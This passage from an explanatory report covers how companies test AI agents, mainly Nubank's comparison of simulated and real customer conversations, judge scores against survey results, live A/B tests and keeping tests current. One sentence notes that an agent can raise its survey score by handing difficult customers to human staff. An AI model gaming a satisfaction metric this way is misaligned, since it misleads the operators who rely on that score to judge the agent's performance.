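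The best evidence comes from Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*. They took four versions of an agent that Nubank had already used to answer questions about card deliveries. For each version, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. A language model judged every conversation on five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The researchers also built a simpler simulator by prompting a strong model directly. The table gives the average failure rates:

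| Version | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 37.9% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst. It reversed versions 1 and 3, though their simulated scores were too close to tell apart. The simpler simulator ranked version 4 last, so a team that relied on it would have rejected its best agent.

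Snowglobe was less reliable at predicting the failure rates themselves. Its average failure rate over the four versions was within a percentage point of the real average, but only because its errors cancelled out. It understated version 1's failure rate by 7.7 percentage points and overstated version 2's by 11.9, so Nubank couldn't correct the scores by subtracting a constant, as the law firm could in the invented example.

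Pearson's correlation was 0.74 and Kendall's tau was 0.67, which Alcobaça and colleagues describe as high. But they compared only four versions. Four of the 24 possible rankings have a tau at least that high, so a random ranking would do as well one time in six. The researchers had also configured the simulator with other real conversations from the same agent, which makes the task easier than predicting results for a new agent.

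The simulated customers were not very lifelike. They wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and experts correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations as simulated. The two simulators scored about the same on one measure of how closely their text resembled real conversations, yet only Snowglobe gave a useful ranking. A company that checks only whether its simulated conversations resemble real ones could therefore choose the wrong simulator.

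### From a judge's scores to customers' opinions

In Nubank's comparison, the same model judged the simulated and real conversations, so similar results for the two don't show that its judgements reflect what customers want. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) provides some evidence on this by comparing the judge's failure rates for successive versions of the card-delivery agent with customers' answers to a survey after each conversation. The survey score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would advise against it.

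Versions with lower failure rates generally had happier customers. The two with the largest improvements cut failures by about 20 to 25 percentage points and gained up to 37 points in the survey. One version that barely improved in testing gained almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. Nubank also used the judge's scores to exclude unpromising versions, so the data can't show how many good versions it excluded by mistake.

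The relationship between test failures and survey scores differs between Nubank's agents. For an agent that discusses overdue debts, failures fell by 3.5 points and the survey score rose by 40. For an agent that answers questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but the survey score rose by only 4.5. The criteria and the previous systems differed, so Nubank has to measure separately for each agent how much an improvement in testing benefits customers.

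A single production measure can also mislead. An agent can raise its survey score by passing difficult customers to human staff, so Nubank also tracks the self-service rate, the share of sessions that end without a request for human help. The law firm would similarly need to count both the mistakes in the final memo and the hours its lawyers spend correcting the agent's work.

### What Nubank's live tests add

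Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent for managing cards. It tried five versions and chose the one that made the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff. That version had a failure rate of 16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the original. In a live A/B test, the new agent's survey score was 36.69 points higher than the card-delivery agent's, and its self-service rate was 4.90 percentage points higher.

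This is good evidence that the new agent was better than the old one, but weak evidence that the version chosen in simulation was the right one, because Alcobaça and colleagues don't report live results for the other four versions. The original version of the new agent might have beaten the old agent by just as much.

The same problem affects a later comparison of models. The researchers screened 29 configurations of open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose a Qwen model that was better than the current model at completing conversations but much worse at retrieving information, with a retrieval failure rate of 35.2% compared with the current model's 2.4%. After they improved its prompt, the self-service rate in a live test was 8.82 points higher, and there was no clear change in the survey score. Only one candidate went live, so nobody knows whether another would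 have done better.

Rajpal and Gupta say that simulation lets Nubank release agents 20 times faster. The written study reports a smaller gain, from 21.2 days per version to 4.4, or 4.8 times faster. That comparison is between two different agents, and the team that built the second could draw on its experience with the first. Rajpal runs the company that sells Snowglobe and is an author of the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

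Nubank's results support using simulation as the bank does, to screen out poor versions before a live test, but not as a replacement for the live test. There is little evidence from elsewhere. Pan and colleagues note that companies usually keep such data private, and Datadog gave no figures for its claim that snapshots with more irrelevant signals predict results in production. For legal agents, the public rankings from Mercor, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis give test scores but no results from live matters.

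### Long tasks in the real world

Open-world evaluations avoid some of the uncertainty by giving an agent a long, real task with live software, websites and people. For example, an evaluator might ask an agent to publish a working phone app or fully review a deal that is still under way. These tasks often have no fixed answer, so people read the record of what the agent did and judge the result.

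This approach can reveal problems that a test designer would not have thought to include. In a constructed data room, for example, the agent won't encounter the seller's software logging users out every hour unless somebody builds that in. Small mistakes can also accumulate over long tasks.

The main objection is that these evaluations are expensive and hard to repeat. If a lawyer needs six hours to check one full review, grading three agents on ten deals takes 180 hours. The deals and websites will have changed by the time a new agent is ready, so its results won't be directly comparable with the earlier ones. With so few trials, chance also has a large effect on the results.

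Some tests use long, real tasks but not a live setting. The Remote Labor Index, for example, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, which took them an average of 29 hours each. Experts judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Another tester can repeat these projects, but Brand and Burnham point out that the agent receives all the necessary information at the start and can't discuss the work with the client.

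The objection rules out using open-world evaluations to compare every small change to an agent, but it is much weaker against using a few of them to find what the ordinary test misses. The law firm could run one parallel review of a live deal each quarter and turn each new kind of failure into a repeatable task. It would still need the precautions for live systems, since a longer task gives an agent more opportunities to do harm.

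### Keeping a test up to date

A test that predicts production results well today may not do so next year, because users ask for different things, tools change, and companies raise their standards as agents improve. Several of the companies behind *AlphaEval* raised their standards while the researchers were still developing the benchmark.

A test can become easier even if its files don't change. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that is now in the past. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened. Two other tasks relied on web pages that were no longer accessible.

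Teams told Pan and colleagues that their prompts, agent harnesses and evaluations had become fitted to the behavior of one model. Switching to a newer model could break the agent, and some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. A test fitted to the old model's mistakes might also miss mistakes the new model makes.

Tasks stop being informative once agents can reliably solve them. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing easy tasks keeps a test useful for comparing strong agents, but it lowers the average score, so scores from before and after aren't comparable.

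Teams commonly update their tests using production records. Pan and colleagues describe teams in several industries that start with a small set of questions and trusted answers, collect real interactions, and add new cases after experts review them. Nubank also uses production results to find gaps in its tests, for example by spotting a group of customers who are consistently less satisfied. It also has to update the tools in its simulator when the real ones change.

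If an agent fails on 5% of live requests but half of the new test cases come from complaints, the test will make the agent look much worse than it is. The law firm should draw most new cases at random from its recent work and report cases from known failures separately. Random cases can also reveal mistakes that nobody complained about, such as a contract missing from a list that looked complete.

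Whenever the firm replaces part of its test, it should run its current agent on both the old and new sets. If the agent scores 72% on the old set and 66% on the new one, the new set is probably about 6 points harder for that agent. Running a second agent on both sets would show whether the change affects both agents equally or alters their ranking. The firm should also compare the new scores with results from the next few deals, since its 13-point correction for the old test may no longer apply.
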